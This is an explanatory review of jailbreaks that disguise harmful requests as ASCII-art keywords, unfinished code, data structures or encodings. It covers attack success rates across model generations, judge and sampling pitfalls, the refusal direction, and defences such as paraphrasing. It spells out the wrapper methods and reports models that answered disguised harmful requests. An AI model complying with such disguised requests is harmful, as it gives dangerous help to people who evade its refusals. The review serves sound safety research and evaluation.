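# Code wrappers, structured formats and ASCII art as vehicles for harmful requests to language models

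## What refusal training teaches and how a change of format is tested

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Companies that offer such models as assistants train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help breaking into a computer or harassing a neighbour. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks rely on role play or persuasion. Others keep the request's meaning but change its format. They put the request inside unfinished program code, a data record, a word puzzle or a multiple-choice question, or show one of its words as ASCII art, a picture built from keyboard characters. The code, record, puzzle or picture is called the wrapper. Models tend to refuse a wrapped request less often than the same request in prose,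 probably because of how developers train them.

### From raw text to refusals

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting it until it is good at predicting the next token at any point. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer is the token that comes next in it. The pretrained model can continue a recipe, a Python file or a hate-filled rant, but it has no settled habit of answering questions or refusing them.

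In instruction tuning, the developer fine-tunes the model on requests paired with good replies. Refusal training works the same way but pairs harmful requests with replies that decline them. Preference training usually follows. The model produces or receives two replies to one request, and the developer shifts it towards the one that people, or another model, rated better. For a harmful request, the better reply is the refusal. In practice, developers mix refusal examples into both instruction tuning and preference training instead of adding them in a separate final stage.

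Most commercial developers keep their training mixtures secret, but the Allen Institute for AI published its own in *Olmo 3* (2025). The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages make up most of it, academic documents 13.6% and code from GitHub 6.89%, with smaller amounts of mathematical web pages and of papers in LaTeX, the markup scientists use to typeset formulas. The larger of the institute's two reasoning models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 2,253,916 prompts, of which 86,224, or about 3.8%, came from three safety collections. Some of those are harmless prompts that the model should answer. If each safety example ran to 1,000 tokens, including the reply, the GitHub code in the pretraining mix would still contain nearly 5,000 times as many tokens as all the safety examples together.

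The same fine-tuning stage includes 669,352 coding prompts, almost eight for every safety prompt, and the target response for these is a working solution. The model therefore gets much more practice at completing code than at refusing requests.

The safety prompts mostly read like things a person might type into a chat window. One sample in *WildGuard* (2024), which documents one of the three collections, asks in a single English sentence for a text implying a stereotype about Japanese people. A second collection, WildJailbreak, is more varied. According to *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), it has 50,050 direct harmful requests written by GPT-4 and 82,728 adversarial ones, each paired with the refusal given to its plain counterpart. Refusal training therefore includes some disguised requests, but it cannot cover every disguise.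 *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that no preference dataset can feasibly cover everything that pretraining covers, and that the model's behaviour becomes hard to predict in the uncovered regions.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested 30 jailbreak methods on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and proposed two ways that safety training can fail. Most later work starts from these two failures.

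They called the first one competing objectives. A model has learned to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. In one test, the prompt told the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. That instruction looks harmless, but a refusal would read oddly after such an opening. GPT-4 gave harmful, on-topic answers to 7 of 32 requests (22%), compared with 2 (6%) when the required opening was only a greeting. With so few successes, and none on Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with either prompt, the comparison supports the idea but gives little indication of how large the effect is.

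Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training does not cover. The clearest case here was Base64, an encoding that turns text into unreadable letters and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned it in pretraining, but its safety training probably included few or no refusal examples in Base64. When both request and reply used the encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests, compared with 3% for the same requests in plain prose. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo stayed at 3%, but only because it could not read the encoded requests; 91% of its replies to them were off topic or showed that it had not understood.

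In 2023, Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data alone would not close the gap, because each new ability adds a kind of input that refusal training must cover. They listed other abilities that safety training had probably missed, including answering in unusual output formats such as JSON, a common notation for data records.

They could not inspect the training data of the closed models they tested, so the two failures remained hypotheses with indirect support. They also found that a repair can be narrow. Claude v1.3, which seems to have been trained specifically against harmful role play, gave no harmful answer under any role-play attack but remained open to other methods. It also refused a harmless control question in the same role-play framing. Peláez-González and colleagues later added a third failure, lack of robustness, which occurs when training covers a harmful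 request but with too few examples to withstand small changes. A wrapper can involve more than one of these failures. For example, refusals are unusual in unfinished code, which also prompts the model to complete it.

### One request in four formats

A request that no model would refuse shows what a wrapper does and does not alter. In prose:

```
How do I bake bread?
```

As a string in a line of code:

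```
question = "How do I bake bread?"
```

As fields in a data record:

```
{"action": "bake", "object": "bread", "wanted": "instructions"}
```

And with one word drawn in ASCII art:

```
How do I bake the thing spelled out here?

####   ####   #####   ###   ####
#   #  #   #  #      #   #  #   #
####   ####   ####   #####  #   #
#   #  #  #   #      #   #  #   #
####   #   #  #####  #   #  ####
```

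Anyone who can read all four versions would answer with the same recipe. The line of code keeps the whole question in its original order. The record puts "bake" and "bread" in separate fields, so the reader has to reconstruct the sentence. The drawing changes the question most, because "bread" no longer appears in the prompt as text and the model has to work it out from the arrangement of hash signs. A word removed and supplied in another form is called a masked keyword.

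The formats also differ in how hard they are to read. A model that misreads the word "bread" in ASCII art as "beard" may answer the wrong question. With a harmful request, the same mistake would produce a reply that neither refuses nor helps, and testers have to decide how to count it.

### From a list of requests to a score

A typical test starts from a fixed list of harmful requests. AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, consists of short, self-contained requests, and many experiments use a subset of 50 chosen to avoid near-duplicates. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists a broader set of 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text only, including 100 that refer to an accompanying passage, and 110 involve images. One of the HarmBench team spent ten minutes on Google with each of 20 sampled items, and found the requested information in half of the AdvBench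 cases and in none of the HarmBench cases with an accompanying passage. An answer to an AdvBench request therefore often adds little to what a search engine offers.

The experimenter gives the model each request first in plain prose, as a baseline, and then inside the wrapper. Without the baseline, the experimenter can't tell whether the format changed the response. Some lists of test requests include ones that hardly deserve a refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a question about tips for using adult dating apps.

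A judge then reads the answers. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge finds a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. The refusal rate is the share that the model openly declines. These rates need not add up to 100%. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, Claude v1.3 refused 6% and gave a harmful answer to 3%. The other 91% were unclear, so counting every request that wasn't refused as a success would wrongly give a success rate of 94%.

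Keyword judges make roughly that mistake, because they count an answer as a success if it contains no stock phrases of refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied one to requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and it classified 96.0% of cases across three small models as successes. A judge model, which is a language model that grades whether an answer is harmful and on topic, put the figure at 2.7%. For one of the three models, 31 of 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. Wrappers can lead to the same error, since a model may decode the puzzle or tidy up the code without providing the harmful content requested.

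Many judge models already in use failed when Mazeika and colleagues tested them on answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, on random harmless paragraphs, and on harmful text about some other subject. They also found that changing the maximum answer length could shift success rates by up to 30% under the older phrase-matching methods. Their own judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the resulting code would not run. This is reasonable for measuring refusal, but the resulting success rate does not measure how much damage the answers could do.

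Even an accurate judge can distort a comparison. Write α for the true share of harmful answers, TPR for the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. With one answer per request, the expected score, as Chouldechova and colleagues set it out, is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. The expected harmfulness scores are 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge's mistakes are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second. The same could happen when comparing prose requests with wrapped ones. If a judge has mostly been used on essays and the wrapped answers come back as code, its errors may account for part of the measured gap.

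### How many attempts

Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw a refusal once and an answer the next time. Many studies allow several attempts per request and count a success if any one of them works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If p is 20%, the same wrapper has a 20% chance of succeeding in one attempt and about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.107.

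One cannot convert a single-attempt success rate into a ten-attempt rate without knowing how the chances vary across requests. The formula's 89% is correct if every request has a 20% chance on each attempt. If a fifth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is also 20%, but ten attempts still give 20%. Real lists of requests fall somewhere in between.

Published comparisons have gone wrong on this point. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper that reported 89% success for its own method against 31% for a rival. The first figure came from picking the best of 392 answers per request, the second from a single answer. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per answer gives about a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sampled 50 answers to each of the 160 prompts mentioned above, unmodified, from Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. The judge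 counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, with a somewhat different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar check on 50 AdvBench requests. When they sent each request once in plain prose, Llama 2 7B produced no successes under any of their judges. When they sent each one 100 times, the keyword judge found at least one success for every request, and the judge model found at least one for half of them. A rough reading by hand put the share near 42%. The exact figures deserve little weight because the model is small and old, and nobody had validated that judge model for this task. Still, if a wrapped request gets ten tries, the prose version should get ten as well, so that successes due to repetition aren't attributed to the format.

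### The refusal direction

Success rates describe behaviour from outside. Some experiments also look at a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each layer while reading a prompt. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), showed that a single direction in this space of numbers largely controls refusal. In a common version of the method, researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refuses, average them again over prompts that it answers, and subtract:

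refusal direction = mean activation (refused) − mean activation (answered).

Arditi and colleagues found that a model refused far fewer harmful requests when they removed the direction from its activations, and refused harmless requests when they added it. Researchers can also measure how closely a prompt's activations align with the direction, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does. If a wrapped request aligns less closely than its prose version, then by this measure it appears less like a request the model would refuse.

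Describing refusal as a single direction inside a model is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering a model along any of them has much the same effect. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found that how a model is trained to refuse changes how it computes refusal internally. The most relevant finding for wrappers is from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), which reports that the signal that a request is harmful appears mainly at the end of the request, and the signal to refuse mainly at the tokens that follow. One signal can be present without the other, so a model that fails to refuse a wrapped request may still have represented it as harmful.

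## Keywords drawn in ASCII art

When ASCII art replaces the one word that makes a request plainly harmful, a model may fail to refuse because it can't read the word. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a jailbreak called ArtPrompt on a version of this idea. They tested how well five families of models read drawn characters, and how often models from those families refused harmful requests with a drawn keyword. The models read the characters badly and seldom refused, as the idea predicts. The models also gave many harmful answers that required knowing the word.

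### Reading drawn characters

The reading test has two parts. The first has 8,424 drawings of single characters, covering 36 letters and digits in 234 fonts. The second has 8,000 drawings of strings two to four characters long, in ten fonts. An answer counts as correct only if it names every character in the drawing.

The best version of GPT-4 identified 25% of the single characters and 3% of the strings. GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 identified 10% to 14% of the single characters and well under 1% of the strings. Because the prompt told the model whether to expect a digit or a letter, guessing would have scored about 5.6% on single characters. The smallest Llama 2 model scored 1%, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly.

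Jiang and colleagues also gave partial credit on the strings, but the exact scores are a safer guide because the partial scores are odd. GPT-3.5 matched more than half of the characters in the strings, although it could name at most 14% of characters on their own. GPT-4, the better reader, matched about 20%.

### Refusals and harmful answers

For the refusal test, Jiang and colleagues took 50 AdvBench requests, removed a keyword from each and supplied it as a drawing. The prompt asked the model to work out the word and then respond to the request. GPT-4, acting as judge model, rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted towards the attack success rate. In plain prose, the five models left 2% of the requests unrefused on average, and 1% of answers were maximally harmful. With drawings in several fonts, the results were:

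| Model | Not refused | Maximally harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 98% | 32% |
| Claude 2 | 60% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 68% | 20% |
| Average | 84% | 52% |

The "not refused" figures come from a keyword judge, which checks only for stock phrases of refusal. When an answer contains none, the model may still have misread the word, answered vaguely, declined in unusual language or given some harmful content without scoring a 5. The average harm score was 3.60. If every refused request scored 1, the answers that were neither refused nor scored 5 averaged about 2.6, well short of full compliance.

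The two measures differed widely for some rival jailbreaks in the same experiment. When one jailbreak wrapped the requests in nested fiction, GPT-4 refused none of them but gave no maximally harmful answers. When another added a computer-optimised string of characters to the end of each request, GPT-3.5 failed to refuse only 30% of requests according to the phrase list, yet gave maximally harmful answers to 54%. The phrase list must have misclassified some harmful answers as refusals.

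The results also depend on the number of attempts. With a single font, the average share of requests not refused fell to 73%, and the average share that drew a maximally harmful response fell to 36%, even though Jiang and colleagues had picked that font for its success. In *ArtPerception*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the original method as trial and error over fonts and words, and estimate that it can take up to 150 queries per request. The single-font figures are therefore fairer to compare with the prose baseline.

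### How a model answers a word it can barely read

GPT-4 could name only one drawn character in four, yet it hardly ever refused and often gave a fully harmful answer. Context may explain this, since the reading test gave none and a request supplies plenty. Someone who sees "How do I bake", followed by a drawing in which only a B is legible, will probably guess "bread". Jiang and colleagues designed the attack on the assumption that models can make the same kind of guess.

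One of their published transcripts supports this. In it, GPT-4 correctly spells out an eleven-letter keyword. If it had read each letter independently with a 25% chance of success, it would have got the whole word right about once in four million tries. It probably inferred the letters it couldn't read from the ones it could and from the rest of the sentence. The drawings were probably also easier to read, since the 25% is an average over 234 fonts and the refusal test used a small set that the models read comparatively well.

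The experiment doesn't show how much models relied on guessing the keyword from the rest of the request rather than reading the drawing. A useful control would have replaced the drawing with a blank. If models had answered those requests just as often, removing the word would have mattered more than drawing it. The same control would be useful for keywords hidden in word puzzles.

Wrong guesses probably also explain part of the gap between 84% and 52%.

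### Better reading restores little refusal

If models fail to refuse mainly because they read the drawings poorly, a model that learns to read them should start refusing again. Jiang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 60% of the single-character drawings, which raised its accuracy on the remaining 40% from about 10% to 72%. When they repeated the single-font attack, the share of maximally harmful answers fell from 72% to 64%.

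On 50 requests, the number of maximally harmful answers fell from 36 to 32, which could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues take the drop as a sign that such training could reduce the problem. It may help a little, but most of the harmful answers remained after a sevenfold improvement in reading. The fine-tuning taught the model to name letters, and none of its examples showed a refusal when the letters spelled something harmful. Better reading can even increase harmful answers, because a model that reads the keyword correctly is less likely to answer the wrong question. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by itself, which may have hidden part of any benefit.

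Yang and colleagues approached the same question without retraining a model. They gave four open models harmless strings of four to ten random letters, drawn in 20 fonts, and recorded how well each model read each style of presentation. They then used the results to present harmful keywords. For Llama 3 8B they compared eight ways of presenting the drawings:

| Correlation with exact reading accuracy | r | p |
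|---|---|---|
| Average harm score | 0.80 | 0.016 |
| Share of maximally harmful answers | 0.72 | 0.044 |
| Share of requests not refused | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The better the model read a presentation, the more harmful its answers were. If accurate reading restored refusal, the last correlation should have been negative, but it was positive and not statistically significant. With only eight points, the true value could lie between about −0.4 and 0.9, so the data can't rule out that accurate reading modestly increased refusal. They do suggest that it mainly helped this model carry out the request.

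Both results fit the earlier finding that a model can represent a request as harmful without producing the signal to refuse.

### Three defences

Jiang and colleagues also tried three existing defences, none of them designed for ASCII art. A perplexity filter uses a small language model to measure how surprising a prompt looks, and blocks it above a threshold. Paraphrasing has GPT-3.5 rewrite the prompt before the target model sees it. Retokenization splits the text into smaller tokens than usual. These are the averages over the five models, with drawings in several fonts:

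| Defence | Not refused | Maximally harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 52% |
| Perplexity filter | 83% | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | 91% | 39% |
| Retokenization | 92% | 52% |

The filter caught almost nothing, perhaps because rows of repeated characters are easy to predict. Retokenization left the average unchanged but raised the share of GPT-4's answers that were maximally harmful from 32% to 56%.

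Paraphrasing was the strongest of the three defences, but the models refused less often with it than without it. On Claude 2, maximally harmful answers fell from 52% to 8%, while unrefused requests rose from 60% to 70%. The rewriting probably damaged the drawing, and the model gave a harmless answer to what was left. This reduces harm but has little to do with recognising a harmful request. The benefit also depends on what the rewriting preserves, and on GPT-4 and Llama 2 the share of maximally harmful answers rose.

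Paraphrasing was similarly inconsistent when Yang and colleagues tested it against their own version of the attack. The rate of maximally harmful answers fell from 29% to 19% on Qwen2 7B and from 25% to 13% on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but rose from 30% to 34% on Llama 3 8B. Separate safety classifiers, which are not specific to ASCII art, did better on most models.

### How newer models read ASCII art

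Models have become better at reading ASCII art since 2024, though how much better depends on the test. Pictures of objects are easier, at least when the model only has to choose from a list. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave models pictures as plain text with four possible labels, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 39% of the time, GPT-5-mini 62% and GPT-4o 75%. GPT-5-mini is newer than GPT-4o, but the limit of 50 output tokens may have lowered its score by leaving little room for reasoning.

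*ASCIIEval* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on 3,526 pictures by human artists and later added models from 2025. People scored about 98%. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, 20 percentage points ahead of the best open model, DeepSeek-V3. Proprietary models had gained more than 10 points over their predecessors from the year before, while open models had barely improved.

Jia's group also found that reading ASCII art is harder to teach than the GPT-3.5 experiment suggests. Training the open model Qwen3 8B on only pictures and answers lowered its score from 28% to 26%. When the training examples also explained the parts of each picture, its score reached 36%. Single letters in a fixed set of fonts are probably much easier to memorise than artists' drawings of dogs and aeroplanes.

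Text drawn in ASCII art is still very hard for language models to read without context. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024) found that respectable scores on one word-reading test were misleading, because some drawings were made of the letters they depicted. Models working from text alone failed on every word that did require visual reading. In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) gave six models drawings of random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits. None of the models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a single string exactly right.

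This test is severe because a reader with a 90% chance of naming each character would get a whole eleven-character string right only 31% of the time. The models did far worse than such a reader. The average similarity between their answers and the correct strings ranged from 12% for GPT-5.2 to 39% for Gemini 3 Flash. Chong ran them at default settings and asked for only the answer, so longer reasoning might help, but two models also failed a simple example at their highest reasoning settings.

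Chong suspects that tokenization makes ASCII art hard for models to read, as do Jia and colleagues. When a B is drawn in hash signs, the signs that form its upright line up vertically on the page. The model receives the drawing as a sequence of tokens, where the rest of each row separates one of these signs from the next, and the tokenizer may group neighbouring characters differently in every row. The model therefore has to reconstruct the vertical alignment.

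A language model can sometimes recognize what an ASCII drawing depicts. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) searched Anthropic's Claude models for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular concepts. In Claude Haiku 3.5, a feature for eyes responded both to prose about eyes and to the eyes of an ASCII face. It responded to an @ sign below the outline of a head but not to an @ sign alone. These results are preliminary and cover faces and animals, not drawn words or refusal. They show that a drawing can activate the same feature as ordinary language, so a model doesn't necessarily lack the information it would need to refuse.

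### Whether newer models refuse

Yang and colleagues reran ArtPrompt on four open models from 2024 and compared it with their own method and with the same requests sent directly. The figures are shares of maximally harmful answers:

| Model | Sent directly | ArtPrompt | ArtPerception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 1% | 12% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 11% | 30% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4% | 27% | 29% |
| Mistral 7B | 45% | 43% | 44–46% |

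The drawings still reduced refusals on three models, though ArtPrompt succeeded less often than its 2024 average of 52%. They made almost no difference on Mistral because it already answered so many of the direct requests. Without the first column, Mistral would look like the model most vulnerable to ASCII art.

The attack also worked on larger commercial models. When Yang and colleagues used the presentation that Llama 3 read best, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave maximally harmful answers to 25% of 160 requests, GPT-4o to 41% and DeepSeek-V3 to 61%. They reported no direct baseline for these three models. GPT-4o was also best at reading ASCII pictures from plain text in the test by Luo and colleagues, but that ability did not make it refuse reliably.

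The most recent rerun covers eleven open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ASCII Attack*, found that ArtPrompt drew harmful answers 36.5% of the time according to one judge, and between 3% and 21% according to four others. They also asked plain questions on the same topics. Under the most lenient judge, two model families showed a striking pattern:

| Model | Plain question | Drawn keyword |
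|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 33% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 40% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 56% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 64% | 69% |

The drawing seems to have accidentally protected the smallest models, probably because they could not recover the request. The largest model in each family gave more harmful answers with the drawing than without it. Gu and colleagues did not measure how well models read the drawings, but Jia and colleagues found that this ability improves with size within the Gemma 3 family. The comparison with plain questions is rough, since those came from a separate run and used milder, more analytical wording. Even so, if reading the drawings better made models refuse again, the larger models should have given fewer harmful answers to the drawn requests.

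Current models may resist ArtPrompt better than these figures suggest. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, could not always reproduce the published success rates of older jailbreaks and suggests that newer models may be less susceptible. Any such improvement could come from refusal training on these attacks, so it would not by itself show that the models had become better at reading ASCII art. None of these experiments measured both reading and refusal on a leading model from 2026.

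Gu and colleagues also tried leaving the harmful request in ordinary text, surrounding it with ASCII characters and presenting the whole as a piece of art. Their main judge found harmful answers to 62% of these prompts and to 42% of matched plain questions. All five judges in the main panel found more harmful answers to the wrapped prompts, but one of three additional classifiers found fewer. Difficulty in reading the keyword can't explain any of the difference, because the request was fully legible. The wrapped prompts were also nearly ten times as long and contained extra detail about the request, so the artistic presentation may explain only part of the difference.

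## Requests placed inside code to be completed

Language models read program code much better than they read ASCII art, so they can usually understand a harmful request placed inside code. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *CodeAttack*, found that eight models often answered such requests anyway. They concluded that models refuse less as a request's form gets further from an ordinary sentence. Later experiments partly support that conclusion, but they also show that plain English in or around the code can cause much of the effect.

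### Three ways to store a sentence

CodeAttack gives the model an unfinished program that contains the request. To complete the program, the model has to work out what the request is and write the answer into the code. Nothing forces it to do so, and it can still reply with a refusal in prose. Ren and colleagues compared three ways of storing the request. With a harmless question, the stored words look like this:

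```
string:  "How do I bake bread?"
queue:   "How", "do", "I", "bake", "bread?"
stack:   "bread?", "bake", "I", "do", "How"
```

A string keeps the sentence whole. A queue separates the words but returns them in the order they went in. A stack returns the last item first, so the words are added in reverse order.

Ren and colleagues tried all 520 AdvBench requests once on each model, with the randomness turned off. They extracted the answers from the surrounding code and had GPT-4 judge them. In a check on 50 requests and three of the models, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters at least 95% of the time. These are the attack success rates:

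| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama 2 70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| Code Llama 70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Published average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

The eight stack figures actually average 77%. The average rises from string to queue to stack, but only the two GPT-4 versions and Claude 2 rise at both steps. Most of the rise from string to queue comes from the two Llama 2 models, which gained 50 points or more once the words were separate. The rise from queue to stack comes entirely from GPT-4 and Claude 2, because the other five models gave fewer harmful answers with the stack than with the queue.

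Llama 2 7B fell furthest, from 88% to 54%. Ren and colleagues found that the smaller models had trouble following the stack version and tended to mistake the first word of the request for the whole task. This protected them by accident, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Base64. An unusual form seems to reduce refusals only if the model can follow it, and the most capable of these eight models could follow the stack.

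GPT-3.5, Claude 1 and Code Llama answered around 90% of the requests even when the sentence was left whole, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of distance from ordinary language. Ren and colleagues also report that CodeAttack got past every model more than 80% of the time. That figure uses whichever of the three structures succeeded most often on each model, chosen after the results were known. No single structure reached 80% on all eight models.

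Only two of the models, GPT-4 (November 2023) and Claude 2, have a plain-prose baseline. Neither gave a harmful answer to any of 50 of the requests in prose, so the wrapper clearly made a difference for them. The lack of a baseline matters more for Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 70B further on code. With the string, the attack's success rate was 93% on Code Llama and 40% on Llama 2 70B. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that better coding ability brings greater risk. Another possible explanation is that the extra training weakened refusals in general, in which case Code Llama would also have answered more of the requests in prose.

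### Code beside a request and code around it

Ren and colleagues also ran smaller experiments, on 50 requests, in which they varied how much of the wrapper was code. When they replaced the code for recovering the request with an English comment, a note in a program that the computer ignores, success with the string version fell from 92% to 60% on Claude 1, from 24% to 2% on Claude 2 and from 12% to 2% on GPT-4. GPT-3.5 answered slightly more often. With the queue version, the same change cut success from 32% to 4% on GPT-4 but barely affected Claude 2.

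Claude 2 and GPT-4 sometimes answered the versions with comments by substituting a harmless task instead of refusing. In one case, the response to a request for a fake news article was a list of healthy eating habits. A keyword judge would count such an answer as a successful attack.

Ren and colleagues also put an unrelated sorting routine in front of the requests. GPT-4 and Claude 2 still gave no harmful answers to the prose requests, so adding code alone had no visible effect. With the queue version, adding the routine raised the success rate from 32% to 42% on GPT-4 (five more requests) and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2 (nine more).

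They attribute this to training on code, which biases models towards completing a program over avoiding harm. That would be a case of competing objectives, in addition to any mismatched generalization.

### Less common programming languages

To see whether the choice of language mattered, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 translate the string version from Python into C++ and Go. They ran each version on 50 requests:

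| Model | Python | C++ | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 92% | 92% | 96% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 16% | 40% |
| Claude 2 | 24% | 72% | 74% |

Go makes up a much smaller share of public code collections than Python or C++, and Ren and colleagues conclude that refusals carry over less well to less popular languages. The GPT-4 results fit this. The rise on Claude 2 from 24% to 74% is more striking but weaker evidence, because C++, a common language, had already brought the rate to 72%, and Go added only one more request. Something other than popularity must explain most of the rise, and the automatic translation may have changed more than the language.

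*CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) found no such effect with its own code jailbreak. On Llama 3.3 70B, the jailbreak succeeded on 98% of requests in Python, Julia and Java and 96% in Go, with up to five attempts per request. Rates this high leave little room for a difference between languages, but the average number of attempts varied, from 1.18 in Python to 1.44 in Julia and 1.58 in both Go and Java. If anything, Python, the most familiar language, worked best on this model.

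### The 2024 wrappers on later models

Liang and colleagues also reran two code wrappers from 2024, CodeAttack and CodeChameleon, on eight later models. CodeChameleon scrambles the order of a request's words and supplies code showing how to restore it. Its instructions also discourage the model from refusing. The original paper, *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reported an average success rate of 77.5% in tests with 820 requests and seven models.

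The retest used 50 AdvBench requests. GPT-5 Chat scored each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success:

| Model | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 6% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 70% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 98% | 100% |
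| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 48% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 80% | 98% |
| Average | 28.3% | 85.5% | 96.3% |

Later models' resistance to CodeAttack did not extend to code wrappers in general. Claude Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to 2 of the 50 requests under CodeAttack, but to 35 under CodeChameleon, a published wrapper of the same age. Testing with CodeAttack alone would therefore suggest that developers had mostly fixed the problem. On 70 requests from HarmBench the averages were lower, at about 20% for CodeAttack and 71% for CodeChameleon, but the gap was still more than 50 points. The fix for CodeAttack may have been as narrow as Claude v1.3's fix for role play.

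The CodeMimicry column is not directly comparable with the other two, because CodeMimicry allows up to five attempts. Its first attempt succeeded 75.5% of the time, lower than the average for CodeChameleon's fixed prompt. Liang and colleagues also extracted the Python programs from the successful answers and found that 97% of them ran. This shows that the code was well formed but not that the answers were dangerous, since a program that only prints a list of steps also runs.

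The 28% for CodeAttack is itself uncertain. Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas (2025), in *BreakFun*, reran all three of its data structures on twelve models, using another standard list of requests and a judge that required specific, usable content. The average success rates were:

| Models | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models run locally | 40% | 47% | 41% |
| Five models reached through an API | 30% | 29% | 76% |
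| All twelve | 36% | 40% | 56% |

This repeats the 2024 pattern. The rate was about the same with the stack as with the string on the local models, which have 7 to 20 billion parameters, but more than doubled with the stack on the API models. It rose from 30% to 77% on GPT-4.1 Mini and from 11% to 55% on Claude 3 Haiku. The choice of data structure could therefore explain much of the difference between the two retests' averages of 28% and 56%.

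Every form of CodeAttack had a success rate of only 8% or 9% against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. The model gave harmful answers to 96% of the same requests under a different code-based jailbreak that Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas designed.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Published success rates for code wrappers also depend on what counts as success. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 of GPT-4o mini's answers to eleven jailbreaks, including both of the 2024 code wrappers, and left out open refusals. Human raters marked whether each answer fully met the original request. By the published accuracy figures, only 73 of the 330 did. The scoring method from CodeAttack counted 115 as successes, and the raters agreed on 53 of those.

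This makes a comparison between 78% in 2024 and 28% in 2026 unreliable, because the later judge accepted only the maximum score. It does not mean that half of CodeAttack's original successes were false. Huang and colleagues ran the method with GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of GPT-4, and by removing refusals they kept only the cases that are hard to classify.

Huang and colleagues rescored the eleven jailbreaks on twelve Llama and GPT models with their own, more accurate judge. The jailbreaks generally succeeded less often on newer models. They also sometimes succeeded less often on small models than on large ones because the small models could not follow complicated instructions, as also happened with Llama 2 7B and the stack.

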